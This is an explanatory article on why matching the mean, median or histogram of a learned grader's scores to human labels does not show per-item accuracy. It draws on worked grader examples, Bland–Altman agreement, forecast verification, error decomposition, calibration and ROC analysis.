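# Why matching label distributions does not show a learned grader is accurate

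## Learned graders and the practice of comparing score distributions

A learned grader is a model that scores outputs in place of a person. The outputs can be school essays, a chatbot's answers, summaries or generated images. The score can be a number on a scale, a pass or fail, or a verdict on which of two outputs is better. Educators call these models essay-scoring engines, AI developers call them reward models, and people who evaluate AI systems call them LLM judges, auto-raters or autograders. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

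People nearly always use a learned grader to save time or money. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary researcher who grades 100 model answers by hand on a scale from 1 to 10, finds that this takes far too long, and gives the job to an LLM along with her scoring guide and a few graded examples. She then asks whether she can trust it. Checking that the grader's scores have about the same mean, median and spread as human scores cannot show that the grader is accurate, although it looks as if it should.

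### How developers make learned graders, and what for

Some learned graders are models fitted to human scores. Developers collect items that people have already scored and adjust the model until its scores come close to theirs, usually by minimizing the average squared difference. Developers typically build essay-scoring engines this way, and the engines' scores are on the human scale from the start.

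Reward models usually come from preferences instead. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which one they prefer, and the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between the two scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

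When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring response has a probability of about 73%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. Their mean can't be meaningfully compared with the human mean until someone rescales them.

Prompting needs no training. The developer gives an existing LLM a rubric, which describes what each score means, and asks it to score an output. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) call an LLM used this way an LLM judge in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) made one by prompting Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a rubric from 0 to 5, where 5 means a correct answer with a sound justification and 0 means a totally wrong or empty answer.

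What a grader has to get right depends on what happens to its scores afterwards. There are four main uses:

- Scoring one item. A student gets a mark for an essay, and the mark has consequences for that student. Here every single score matters.
- Estimating an average. An evaluator wants to know how well a model does over a whole test, or which of several models does better. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) calls its LLM judge suitable for measuring relative progress across models, on evidence that includes a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores (1 would mean the same order throughout, 0 no relation).
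- Choosing among answers. A system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n selection. Only the order of the scores matters, and only among answers to the same prompt.
- Supplying the reward in training. A developer trains a model to produce outputs that the grader scores highly, which means that training also rewards whatever the grader overrates. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, count this among the ways people already use LLM judges, and Shih and colleagues propose it as a next step for theirs.

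### Marginal and joint distributions

Suppose people have scored ten answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The score a person gives an item is its human label. The marginal distribution of the labels is how often each score occurs: one 1, two 2s, four 3s, two 4s and one 5. It leaves out which answer got which score. The mean, the median and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) all summarize the marginal distribution.

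The joint distribution gives the number of answers with each pair of grader score and human label. For example, it includes the number of answers that people scored 2 and the grader scored 4. Adding up these counts gives both marginal distributions, but the marginal distributions are not enough to recover the joint distribution.

Both of these distributions cover a set of items. They are different from the distribution of labels that many raters give to one item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares distributions over raters, using the votes of nine LLM judges and 100 human annotators on the same item.

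The inference is that a grader is accurate because its scores have the same mean, median and spread as the human labels. These statistics describe the two marginal distributions, but accuracy, in the sense that the grader's score is close to the human label on the same item, is a property of the joint distribution. Three invented graders for the ten answers show how weak the link between matching marginals and accuracy can be.

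| Answer | Human label | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exact matches with the human label | | 8 | 0 | 4 |

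All three graders assign the same ten scores overall as the people did, so the whole marginal distribution matches, not only the mean, median and variance. Histograms of the four columns would be identical.

Grader A is good, disagreeing with people on just two answers, by one point each. Grader B gives its only 5 to an answer that people scored 2, and it gives both the best and the worst answer a 3. Grader C reverses the human order, giving the worst answer a 5 and the best a 1. Someone who used grader C to pick the best of the ten answers would pick the worst. Its four exact matches are all in the middle of the scale, where reversing the order doesn't change the score. Grader C therefore looks better than grader B to anyone who only counts matches.

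### Why the comparison is attractive

Comparing score distributions appeals to evaluators mainly because it doesn't require human and grader scores for the same items. An evaluator can take human scores from last year's answers, or just a published mean and standard deviation, and compare them with grader scores on this year's answers. The result fits in one chart, and overlapping curves are easy to read. The comparison also catches some faults, such as a grader that gives almost everything a 4. Some studies of essay grading also use average scores as evidence, and some developers tune a judge's prompt until its score distribution resembles the human one.

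The study by Shih and colleagues is a fairly pure example of comparing score distributions. Their judge and three human annotators scored the outputs of three models on 280 items made up of text, audio, video and images. The evidence for the judge is a table of twelve averages (three models, four kinds of input) and a plot of score curves, which they describe as closely tracking the human ones. They call the judge reliable for comparing models but do not report how often the judge and an annotator gave the same answer the same score.

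The averages are decent evidence for the narrow claim about comparing these three models, because within each kind of input the judge ranks them in the same order as the annotators' mean does. Shih and colleagues describe the judge as slightly stricter than people, typically by 0.1 to 0.3 points, but their table does not support this. The judge's average is below the annotators' in six of the twelve cases, equal in one and above in five. Over all twelve, the difference is about 0.01 points. Yet the judge, itself a Gemini model, scores Gemini 2.5 above the human mean in all four cases, by up to 0.54 points, and Qwen 2.5 below it in all four, by up to 0.37. With so few averages this could be chance, but someone who compared only the overall means would not see it.

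More careful work also starts from the marginal distributions. The first check in *Skewed Score* estimates the average difference between the grader's scores and the human's. If that difference is almost certainly within a small zone around zero, the researcher can conclude that the two are "practically equivalent in terms of their scoring". The statistical model behind this check has a term for the grader but none for the answer, so it would estimate a difference of zero for each of graders A, B and C. Ten answers would leave too much uncertainty to declare equivalence, but if the same pattern were repeated over thousands of answers, all three would pass. Dubois and colleagues go on to add terms for individual items, which would separate the three graders, but the first check alone would not.

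Choi and colleagues' main measure of what they call absolute alignment with humans is a distance between distributions. For seven LLM judges and a range of text and image tasks, they used a statistical model to estimate each sample's quality as seen by the judge and by human raters. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of estimates, which is roughly how far values must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distances ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, with no clear difference between text and images.

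On individual samples, the correlation between judge scores and human scores was between 0.2 and 0.5 on the text tasks and close to zero on the image tasks. Choi and colleagues note this difference and suggest that on images the judges may respond to different aspects of quality than people do. None of the distances was zero, so the distributions did not match exactly, as they did in the ten-answer example. Still, the distances were about the same for judges that tracked people moderately and for judges that hardly tracked them, which is a weakness in a measure of alignment.

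A grader that fails the comparison may still be useful. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven LLM graders with teaching assistants. The grader whose average was closest to the assistants' (6.3 points too low out of 100) had the lowest correlation with their marks, 0.46, while one that marked 41 points too low had the highest, 0.74.

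DeShong and colleagues compared judges only with other judges. They also computed the Wasserstein distance between score distributions, but used rank correlation to choose which judges to carry forward. They add that judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, and that only independent grading by experts can show whether the scores track expert judgement.

### The same mistake in medicine

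Medical statisticians faced this problem decades before LLM judges existed. When a clinic wants to replace an awkward measuring method with a cheaper or gentler one, researchers measure a group of patients with both and decide whether the two agree. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman each came across the question around 1978, and in 1983 they published a critique of the usual ways of answering it in *The Statistician*.

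In *Agreed Statistics*, their 2012 retrospective, Bland and Altman recall how medical researchers had been comparing two measurement methods. Most computed the correlation between them. Others tested whether the slope of a regression line was 1 or whether the means differed, and Bland and Altman call both of these tests "deeply flawed". The test of means is similar to checking that a grader's average score matches the human average.

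Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, explain that similar averages can hide poor agreement between instruments, because readings that are far too high for some patients and far too low for others cancel out. They also note that researchers tend to read a non-significant difference as agreement, even though significance depends on the power of the study. A small, noisy study will rarely find a significant difference, so an instrument is more likely to pass when the evidence is weak.

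Altman and Bland instead subtracted one method's reading from the other's for each subject, then computed the mean, d, and standard deviation, s, of these differences. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s. These two values are called the 95% limits of agreement, and the difference between the two methods' readings on the same person will usually fall between them.

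Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters for peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out. Seventeen people used both a large meter and a mini meter. The distributions of the readings printed in the paper match very closely. The means are 450 and 452 litres per minute, the medians 434 and 445, and the standard deviations 116 and 113. The correlation between the two meters' readings is 0.94.

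The differences (large meter minus mini meter) have a mean of −2.1 and a standard deviation of 38.8, so the limits of agreement are about −80 and +76 litres per minute. One person got 178 on the large meter and 259 on the mini meter. Bland and Altman judged discrepancies of this size unacceptable for clinical purposes.

In Bland and Altman's other example, a test of means would also have given the wrong answer, this time by counting against an acceptable new method. Two methods of measuring oxygen saturation differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.70, so the test would have found a significant difference. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 points, narrow enough for Bland and Altman to be confident that the new method could replace the old one.

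Some researchers continued the practice after the critique. Zaki and colleagues reviewed 210 agreement studies from 2007 to 2009 and found that 178 used limits of agreement, but 38 compared means, in some cases alongside better methods. In one study that compared means, researchers tested a new way of tracking bone motion, found no statistically significant average difference, and reported excellent accuracy.

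For limits of agreement to apply, the mean and standard deviation of the differences should be about the same for low readings as for high ones. Bland and Altman suggest checking this by plotting each difference against the average of the two readings. The method does not determine how narrow the limits have to be. *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) calls that a clinical decision, not a statistical one, and researchers should make it before they see the results. The method also does not treat the older instrument as the truth. The large flow meter did not always give the same reading when the same person blew twice, and a second human rater will not always agree with the first.

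The same calculation works for graders if human labels exist for the items the grader scored. For the ten answers, the mean difference between grader and human is zero for all three graders. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.47 for grader A, 1.63 for grader B and 2.31 for grader C, which gives limits of about ±0.9, ±3.2 and ±4.5 points. These limits are only rough because ten whole-number scores are far from a normal distribution, and grader C's limits exceed the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 4 points. They still rank grader C last, although it had more exact matches than grader B. A teacher might accept limits of ±0.9 points for practice essays but not for a final exam.

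## Why equal means, medians and spreads leave per-item agreement open

Graders A, B and C gave the same ten scores and differed only in which answer got which score. That is enough for a general argument, which holds for any scale, subject or kind of grader:

1. A marginal statistic, such as the mean or the share of 5s, depends only on which scores occur and how often.
2. Shuffling a grader's scores among the items leaves the number of 1s, 2s and so on as it was, so every marginal statistic keeps its value.
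3. Shuffling can change the grader's error on every item.
4. A marginal statistic therefore has the same value for an accurate grader and for a badly wrong one, and it cannot measure per-item accuracy.

Grader B's scores, for example, are the human labels shuffled so that every answer has a wrong score. There are 37,800 ways to give ten answers one 1, two 2s, four 3s, two 4s and one 5. One of them matches the human labels exactly, and another 20 are as good as grader A's, with two answers off by one point each. So only 21 of the 37,800, or 1 in 1,800, are at least as accurate as grader A's. An evaluator who knows only that the distributions match can't tell which of the 37,800 the grader produced.

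The argument fails only when all the human labels are the same or all the grader's scores are the same. Shuffling then can't change the average error, so the marginal distributions determine it.

Real graders read the answers, and a model trained on thousands of human scores is far more likely to resemble grader A than grader C. But that confidence comes from knowing how the developer made the grader. Matching score distributions add to it only if good graders match more often than bad ones do. That depends on what kinds of graders people build, which a chart of the two distributions doesn't show.

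Comparing averages within groups of items is more informative than comparing overall averages. Shih and colleagues reported averages for each model and each kind of input. Those averages would change if scores moved from one model's outputs to another's, but not if scores moved among one model's outputs on the same kind of input. Smaller groups allow fewer such rearrangements, and with one item in each group, comparing averages is the same as checking per-item agreement.

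Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City from 1993 and 1994. One method they tested was to repeat the previous day's high. This gives nearly the same distribution as the observations, because the forecasts are the same temperatures moved by one day. Its mean error was only 0.15°F, since forecasts that were too warm and too cold cancelled out. Human forecasters at the National Weather Service looked worse by that measure, with a mean error of 0.49°F on the warm side, but they were more accurate on individual days. Ignoring direction, their forecasts missed by 2.8°F on average, compared with 6.6°F for repeating the previous day's high.

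### Judging forecasts by the joint distribution

In meteorology, Murphy and Winkler (1987) argued in *A general framework for forecast verification* for judging forecasts on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. As Brooks and Doswell summarize the reasoning, this distribution contains all the information about the forecasts' quality except what depends on their order in time.

Murphy and Winkler split the joint distribution in two ways. With grader scores in place of forecasts and human labels in place of observations, the two versions are:

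share of items with score s and label h = (share with score s) × (share of those that people labelled h)

share of items with score s and label h = (share with label h) × (share of those that the grader scored s)

In both lines, the first factor comes from a marginal distribution. Comparing score distributions compares these two first factors and ignores the second ones, but only the second factors relate scores to labels. For example, graders A and B both give a 3 to four answers. The human labels for those answers are 2, 3, 3 and 3 for grader A, and 1, 4, 4 and 5 for grader B.

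On a scale from 1 to 5, there are 25 possible pairs of score and label. Their shares must add up to 100%, so 24 numbers are enough to describe the joint distribution. The two marginal distributions provide four each, so an evaluator who knows both exactly still lacks the other 16.

Estimating the whole joint distribution takes a lot of data. For day-to-day temperature changes in whole degrees, Brooks and Doswell would have needed to estimate 5,328 numbers for each forecasting method, from 590 forecasts. They grouped the changes into 11 bins, mostly five degrees wide, which reduced the count to 120. That is still a lot, and most evaluators want a shorter summary. In *Forecast verification*, an online guide, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists many shorter options and the question each one answers. The group includes histograms and box plots, but warns that neither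 gives any information on how forecasts correspond to observations.

### How much error remains after a match

Mean squared error summarizes the joint distribution as one number, and simple algebra splits the error into two parts, only one of which can be detected by comparing means and spreads.

Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the grader's scores, and M and S the mean and standard deviation of the human labels. (The standard deviations here divide by the number of items, as the variance of 1.2 for the ten answers did.) For any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applying this to the differences between grader score and human label gives:

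mean squared error = (m − M)² + variance of the differences

The variance of a difference depends on the two spreads and on the correlation ρ:

variance of the differences = s² + S² − 2ρsS

Since s² + S² is the same as (s − S)² + 2sS, the result is:

mean squared error = (m − M)² + (s − S)² + 2sS(1 − ρ)

This is exact for any set of items, whatever the shape of the distributions. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) use the same formula in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* to examine models that predict river flow from rainfall. For a river, the difference in means is an error in the total volume of water, and the difference in standard deviations is an error in how much the flow varies. The correlation reflects timing and shape. A model could predict the right amount of water and the right number of floods but predict the floods for the wrong weeks.

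If the means match and both spreads equal σ, the first two terms are zero and this remains:

mean squared error = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Also matching the medians, or the whole histograms, doesn't reduce it any further. For the ten answers, σ² is 1.2, which gives the following results. The last row shows a "grader" that gives every answer the human mean, 3, without reading it.

| Grader | ρ | Mean squared error | Square root of the error, in points |
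|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| C | −1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Always 3 | undefined | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Grader B's error of 2.4 is exactly the error expected from shuffling the scores at random. It equals the average error over all 37,800 ways of assigning the scores, because the correlation averages zero across those assignments.

Giving every item the average score does better than graders B and C. The mean squared error of this constant is always σ², while a grader that matches the human mean and spread has an error of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is larger than σ² whenever the correlation ρ is below 0.5. Hydrologists routinely make this comparison with a standard measure, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observations. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. With matched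 means and spreads, the efficiency equals 2ρ − 1, which is 0.83 for grader A, −1 for grader B and −3 for grader C.

The constant is still useless for choosing between two answers, whereas a grader with a correlation of 0.4 could help. The comparison shows that wide-ranging scores add error when the grader often gives the extreme ones to the wrong items. Gupta and colleagues show that, for any positive correlation below 1, squared error is lowest when the predictions have a smaller spread than the observations, as a calibrated grader's scores do. A developer who widens such a grader's scores to match the human spread makes it less accurate.

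Even a high correlation leaves more error than many people would guess. At ρ = 0.9, the root mean squared error is 45% of the standard deviation, or almost 7 points on an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 15 points.

In Bland and Altman's comparison of two peak flow meters, the mean squared difference between the meters was about 1,500 (L/min)². The difference in means accounts for about 4 of this and the difference in standard deviations for about 9, together around 1% of the total. The other 99% comes from the term that depends on the correlation, even though the correlation was 0.94.

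### The best and worst cases for two matched distributions

The marginal distributions put some limits on the joint distribution, which the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding worked out. Suppose people gave 70% of answers a 3 or lower, and the grader also gave 70% of answers a 3 or lower. The share of answers that both scored 3 or lower can't be more than 70%. It also can't be less than 40%, because two groups that each contain 70% of the answers must overlap by at least 70 + 70 − 100 = 40%.

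The ten answers have these shares. For grader A the overlap is 70%, the highest possible, and for graders B and C it is 40%, the lowest possible. For any pair of cut-offs, the overlap is at most the smaller of the two shares, and at least their sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative.

A grader that puts the items in the same order as people do reaches the upper limit at every cut-off. Grader C reverses the human order, so it reaches the lower limit at every cut-off. These two orderings also give the smallest and largest mean squared error that the marginals allow, respectively. When the two distributions are identical, the smallest possible error is zero, so the grader could be perfect.

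The mean squared error can't exceed 4σ², since ρ can't go below −1, but this is a weak guarantee. If human labels on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of only 0.3, a grader with the same mean and spread can't have a root mean squared error above 0.6 points. An evaluator could truthfully report that figure as a success, but it is low mostly because the labels vary so little. Giving every item the mean label would produce a root mean squared error of only 0.3.

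When the distribution is lopsided, ρ can't reach −1, so the worst case is milder. The most common example is pass/fail grading, where most items pass.

### Pass/fail verdicts

Suppose people and the grader each pass a share p of the answers. Because the pass rates are equal, the grader must wrongly fail one good answer for every bad answer it wrongly passes. If it wrongly passes a share w of all answers, its mistakes total 2w, and it agrees with people on the remaining 1 − 2w.

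The value of w can range from zero to the smaller of the share of passes and the share of failures, because the grader can't wrongly pass more answers than people failed, or wrongly fail more than people passed. Agreement therefore lies between |2p − 1| and 1.

If the grader and the people each pass 90% of answers, they must agree on at least 80% of them. That minimum occurs if people fail ten of 100 answers and the grader fails ten different ones, so that they agree only on the 80 that both pass. The grader then misses all ten bad answers and rejects ten good ones, which makes it useless for catching bad answers.

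| Pass rate of both | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if the verdicts are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% | just over 98% |

The last column shows p² + (1 − p)², the agreement expected from a grader that fails the right number of answers at random. At a pass rate of 90%, this is barely above the minimum. Measures such as kappa subtract this agreement because it can arise by chance. A grader with a 90% pass rate needs to catch only five of the ten failures to reach 90% agreement. Passing all 100 answers unread would also give 90% agreement.

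So equal pass rates can guarantee high agreement only where high agreement is easy to get. Where half of the answers fail, the grader could match the pass rate and still be wrong on every answer.

### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, provided that people and the grader scored the same items. If the grader gives more 4s than people do, it must have given a 4 to at least one item that people labeled differently. The average absolute error per item is at least as large as the difference in means, and the mean squared error is at least (m − M)² + (s − S)². The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of scores and labels is also a lower bound on the average absolute error, because it equals the error that would remain if the grader had ranked the items in the same order as people did.

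If the human scores come from other items, such as last year's essays, none of this follows. The new essays may simply be better.

For pass/fail verdicts, the difference between the two pass rates is the minimum rate of disagreement. The actual rate can be much higher, as in a made-up year of rain forecasts from the guide *Forecast verification*. The forecasters predicted rain on 120 days and it rained on 105, so at least 15 forecasts were wrong. The actual number was 61, because it stayed dry on 38 days with a forecast of rain and rained on 23 days without one. The totals alone would have allowed anything from 15 to 225 wrong forecasts.

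But a mismatch doesn't prove that a grader is useless. Suppose grader D halves every human label and adds 2.5, so that labels from 1 to 5 become scores from 3 to 5. Its mean on the ten answers is 4 instead of 3, and its standard deviation is half the human one. Its mean squared error is 1.3, slightly worse than always giving a 3. Grader D would fail a comparison of distributions, yet it ranks the answers exactly as the human labels do, so its top-scored answer is the right one. Doubling its scores and subtracting 5 would remove all of the error. No linear rescaling can do this for grader B, which passes the comparison. Its scores have zero correlation with the human labels, so the best rescaling gives every answer a 3.

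Something similar happened with real forecasts. The US Climate Prediction Center forecasts, up to a year ahead, the chances that a month or season will be cooler or warmer, and drier or wetter, than normal. The Center set the boundaries so that each of three categories (below, near and above normal) covered a third of the years from 1961 to 1990. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) found that the average forecast probability for each category was close to a third, although 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than the earlier period. The forecasts therefore had strong cool and dry biases, and on the usual skill score they scored hardly better than always forecasting a third for each category.

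The outlooks looked considerably better when Wilks examined the joint distribution. Warm seasons were more frequent when the forecast probability of one was higher, although the probabilities and the observed frequencies differed widely. This held for temperature at every lead time and for rain and snow up to a few months ahead. Wilks concluded that the skill score understated how useful the outlooks could be, and noted that forecasts with quite different kinds of error can get the same score on any single measure.

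A bias like this is often easy to correct once someone has paired data that reveal it. Even grader C, the worst of the three graders with matching distributions, becomes perfect if its user subtracts each score from 6. Its histogram looks the same before and after the correction, so it can't be used to tell that a correction is needed.

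## Calibration and discrimination

In statistics, calibration is whether users can take a score at face value, and discrimination is whether better items get higher scores. Grader D discriminates perfectly because it puts the ten answers in the right order, but it is badly calibrated because it gives the worst of them a 3.

Comparing score distributions measures neither calibration nor discrimination. This is easy to miss because people also call a grader "calibrated" when its average score or histogram matches the human one.

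### Four meanings of "calibrated"

| Name | What has to match | Needs human labels for the same items? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration in the large | The average score and the average human label | No |
| Marginal calibration | How often the grader gives each score and how often people do | No |
| Calibration | Each score and the average human label of the items that got it | Yes |
| Calibration within subgroups | Each score and the average human label, separately for each kind of item | Yes |

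Graders A, B and C are all calibrated in the large and marginally calibrated. To check calibration in its usual sense, an evaluator collects the items with a given score and averages their human labels. For the ten answers this gives:

| Score | Average label, grader A | Average label, grader B | Average label, grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 3 |
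| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A calibrated grader's column would match the first column. Grader A's column comes close, differing only at 2 and 3. Grader B's column rises and then falls, and grader C's decreases as the first column increases.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defined marginal calibration for forecasts that are whole probability distributions, such as a distribution over possible wind speeds. Such forecasts are marginally calibrated if their long-run average equals the average of the distributions that the outcomes come from. A grader usually gives a single score, so the closest equivalent is a match between the histogram of its scores and the histogram of the labels.

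One of their examples is a noisy version of grader C. Each day, a number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is μ plus random noise that also has standard deviation 1. The forecaster knows μ but gets its sign wrong, so predicts −μ plus noise. Positive and negative values of μ are equally common, so in the long run the forecasts have exactly the right distribution. But the correlation between the centre of the forecast and the outcome is −0.71.

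Another of their forecasters ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every day. This forecaster is also marginally calibrated, and it passes a stricter test that uses paired data, because the outcome falls in each tenth of the forecast distribution on a tenth of the days. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, this test could not distinguish the uninformed forecaster from an ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecast distributions among those that are calibrated.

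Medical statisticians arrange the kinds of calibration in order of strictness. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, did this for models that predict a patient's risk of some event, and distinguished four levels:

- Mean calibration is calibration in the large. The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration also requires that predictions are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too timid.
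- Moderate calibration means that among patients with a predicted risk of R%, R% have the event. This is calibration in the usual sense.
- Strong calibration requires the same for every combination of patient characteristics in the model.

Each level implies the weaker ones, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* points out. Marginal calibration does not fit into this order. Graders A, B and C have it without being moderately calibrated, and a calibrated grader usually lacks it, for reasons shown in the algebra below.

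Evaluators check weak calibration with the calibration slope, which should be 1. The guide *Calibration* explains that a slope below 1 suggests predictions that are too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. For scores on a numerical scale, the equivalent is the slope of the straight line that best predicts human labels from scores. This slope is 0.92 for grader A, 0 for grader B, −1 for grader C and 2 for grader D, whose scores are too moderate.

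Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration. They prove that acting on the predicted risks of a moderately calibrated model does no worse on average than treating everybody or nobody. Strong calibration would be better for decisions about individuals, but they consider it unrealistic and think pursuing it encourages overly complex models.

A moderately calibrated grader can still make errors that cancel between different kinds of items. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with weather forecasts. On some days the forecast is 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and on others it is 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow. Suppose the two groups of days are equally large, and it rains on 20% of the first and 40% of the second. The forecast of 30% rain is then right on average but wrong for both groups. In the same way, a grader's 4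 could correspond to an average human label of 3.5 for long essays and 4.5 for short ones. A student who writes short essays could fairly complain that this grader underrates them, even though it is calibrated over all essays.

Although developers can't check every possible subgroup, they can check a few that matter, such as subjects, languages or levels of difficulty, and graders do fail these checks.

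### Discrimination and the area under the ROC curve

The usual measure of discrimination needs items in two classes, such as good and bad answers. An evaluator picks a cut-off score, passes every answer above it, and records the share of good answers and the share of bad answers that passed. Repeating this for every cut-off and plotting the first share against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

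The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

If answers with a human label of 4 or 5 count as good, three of the ten answers are good and seven are not, which gives 21 pairs of one good answer and one that is not. Grader A scores the good answer higher in all 21 pairs, so its area is 1. Grader C scores it lower in all 21, so its area is 0. Grader B scores it higher in nine pairs, lower in nine and the same in three, so its area is 0.5. The three graders have identical histograms, but their areas range from the lowest possible value to the highest.

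The area depends only on the order of the scores, so Grader D also has an area of 1, even though a pass mark of 3 would fail none of the answers it scored.

The opposite extreme is a constant grader that gives every answer a 3. The average human label of those answers is also 3, so the grader is perfectly calibrated. It ties every pair of answers, so its area under the curve is 0.5. For pass/fail labels, the equivalent grader gives every answer the base rate as its chance of passing, which is 70% if people pass 70% of answers.

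Real models can also discriminate about equally well but differ in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models that estimate a patient's risk of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Their areas under the curve were all between 0.81 and 0.84. An ordinary logistic regression and a neural network were well calibrated throughout, but a random forest overestimated the risk in part of the range, and a support vector machine underestimated it. A doctor could use any of the five to judge which of two patients is at greater risk, but treating everyone above a 10% risk would mean treating different patients depending on the model.

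If answers scored 4 have an average label of 3.2, an evaluator can correct the calibration by replacing every 4 with 3.2. Replacements that keep the scores in the same order don't change the area under the curve, so they can't improve a poor ranking.

### Splitting the Brier score

For pass/fail labels, a grader can report the probability that people would pass an answer. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared error of such probabilities, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, split it into three parts:

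Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Here is an invented grader that has scored 100 answers.

| Grader's probability of a pass | Answers | Answers that people passed | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The average probability is 50% and people passed 50 of the 100 answers, so the grader is calibrated in the large. It is overconfident at both ends. The three parts are:

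- Reliability is the average squared gap between the grader's probability and the actual pass rate. Here it is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.008. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's pass rate and the overall pass rate. Here it is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.072. It is high if the grader has sorted the answers into groups that really differ.
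- Uncertainty is the overall pass rate times the overall failure rate, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the human labels.

The Brier score is therefore 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186. The next table compares this grader with three others on the same 100 answers. One reports 20%, 50% and 80% for the three groups, one always reports 50%, and one swaps the 10% and the 90%.

| Grader | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
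|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10%, 50%, 90%) | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrated (20%, 50%, 80%) | 0 | 0.072 | 0.178 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Swapped (90%, 50%, 10%) | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.570 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The swapped grader reports each probability as often as the original grader does, so histograms of their outputs would be the same. The swapped grader's Brier score is three times the original's and more than twice that of the grader that always reports 50%. The swapped grader's resolution is still 0.072, because it divides the answers into the same groups and only attaches the wrong probabilities to them.

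Expected calibration error is the measure AI researchers report most often. It is the average absolute gap between predicted probability and actual rate, weighted by the number of items. For the original grader, this is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. Real graders output many probabilities, so evaluators first sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average predicted probability with the actual rate in each bin.

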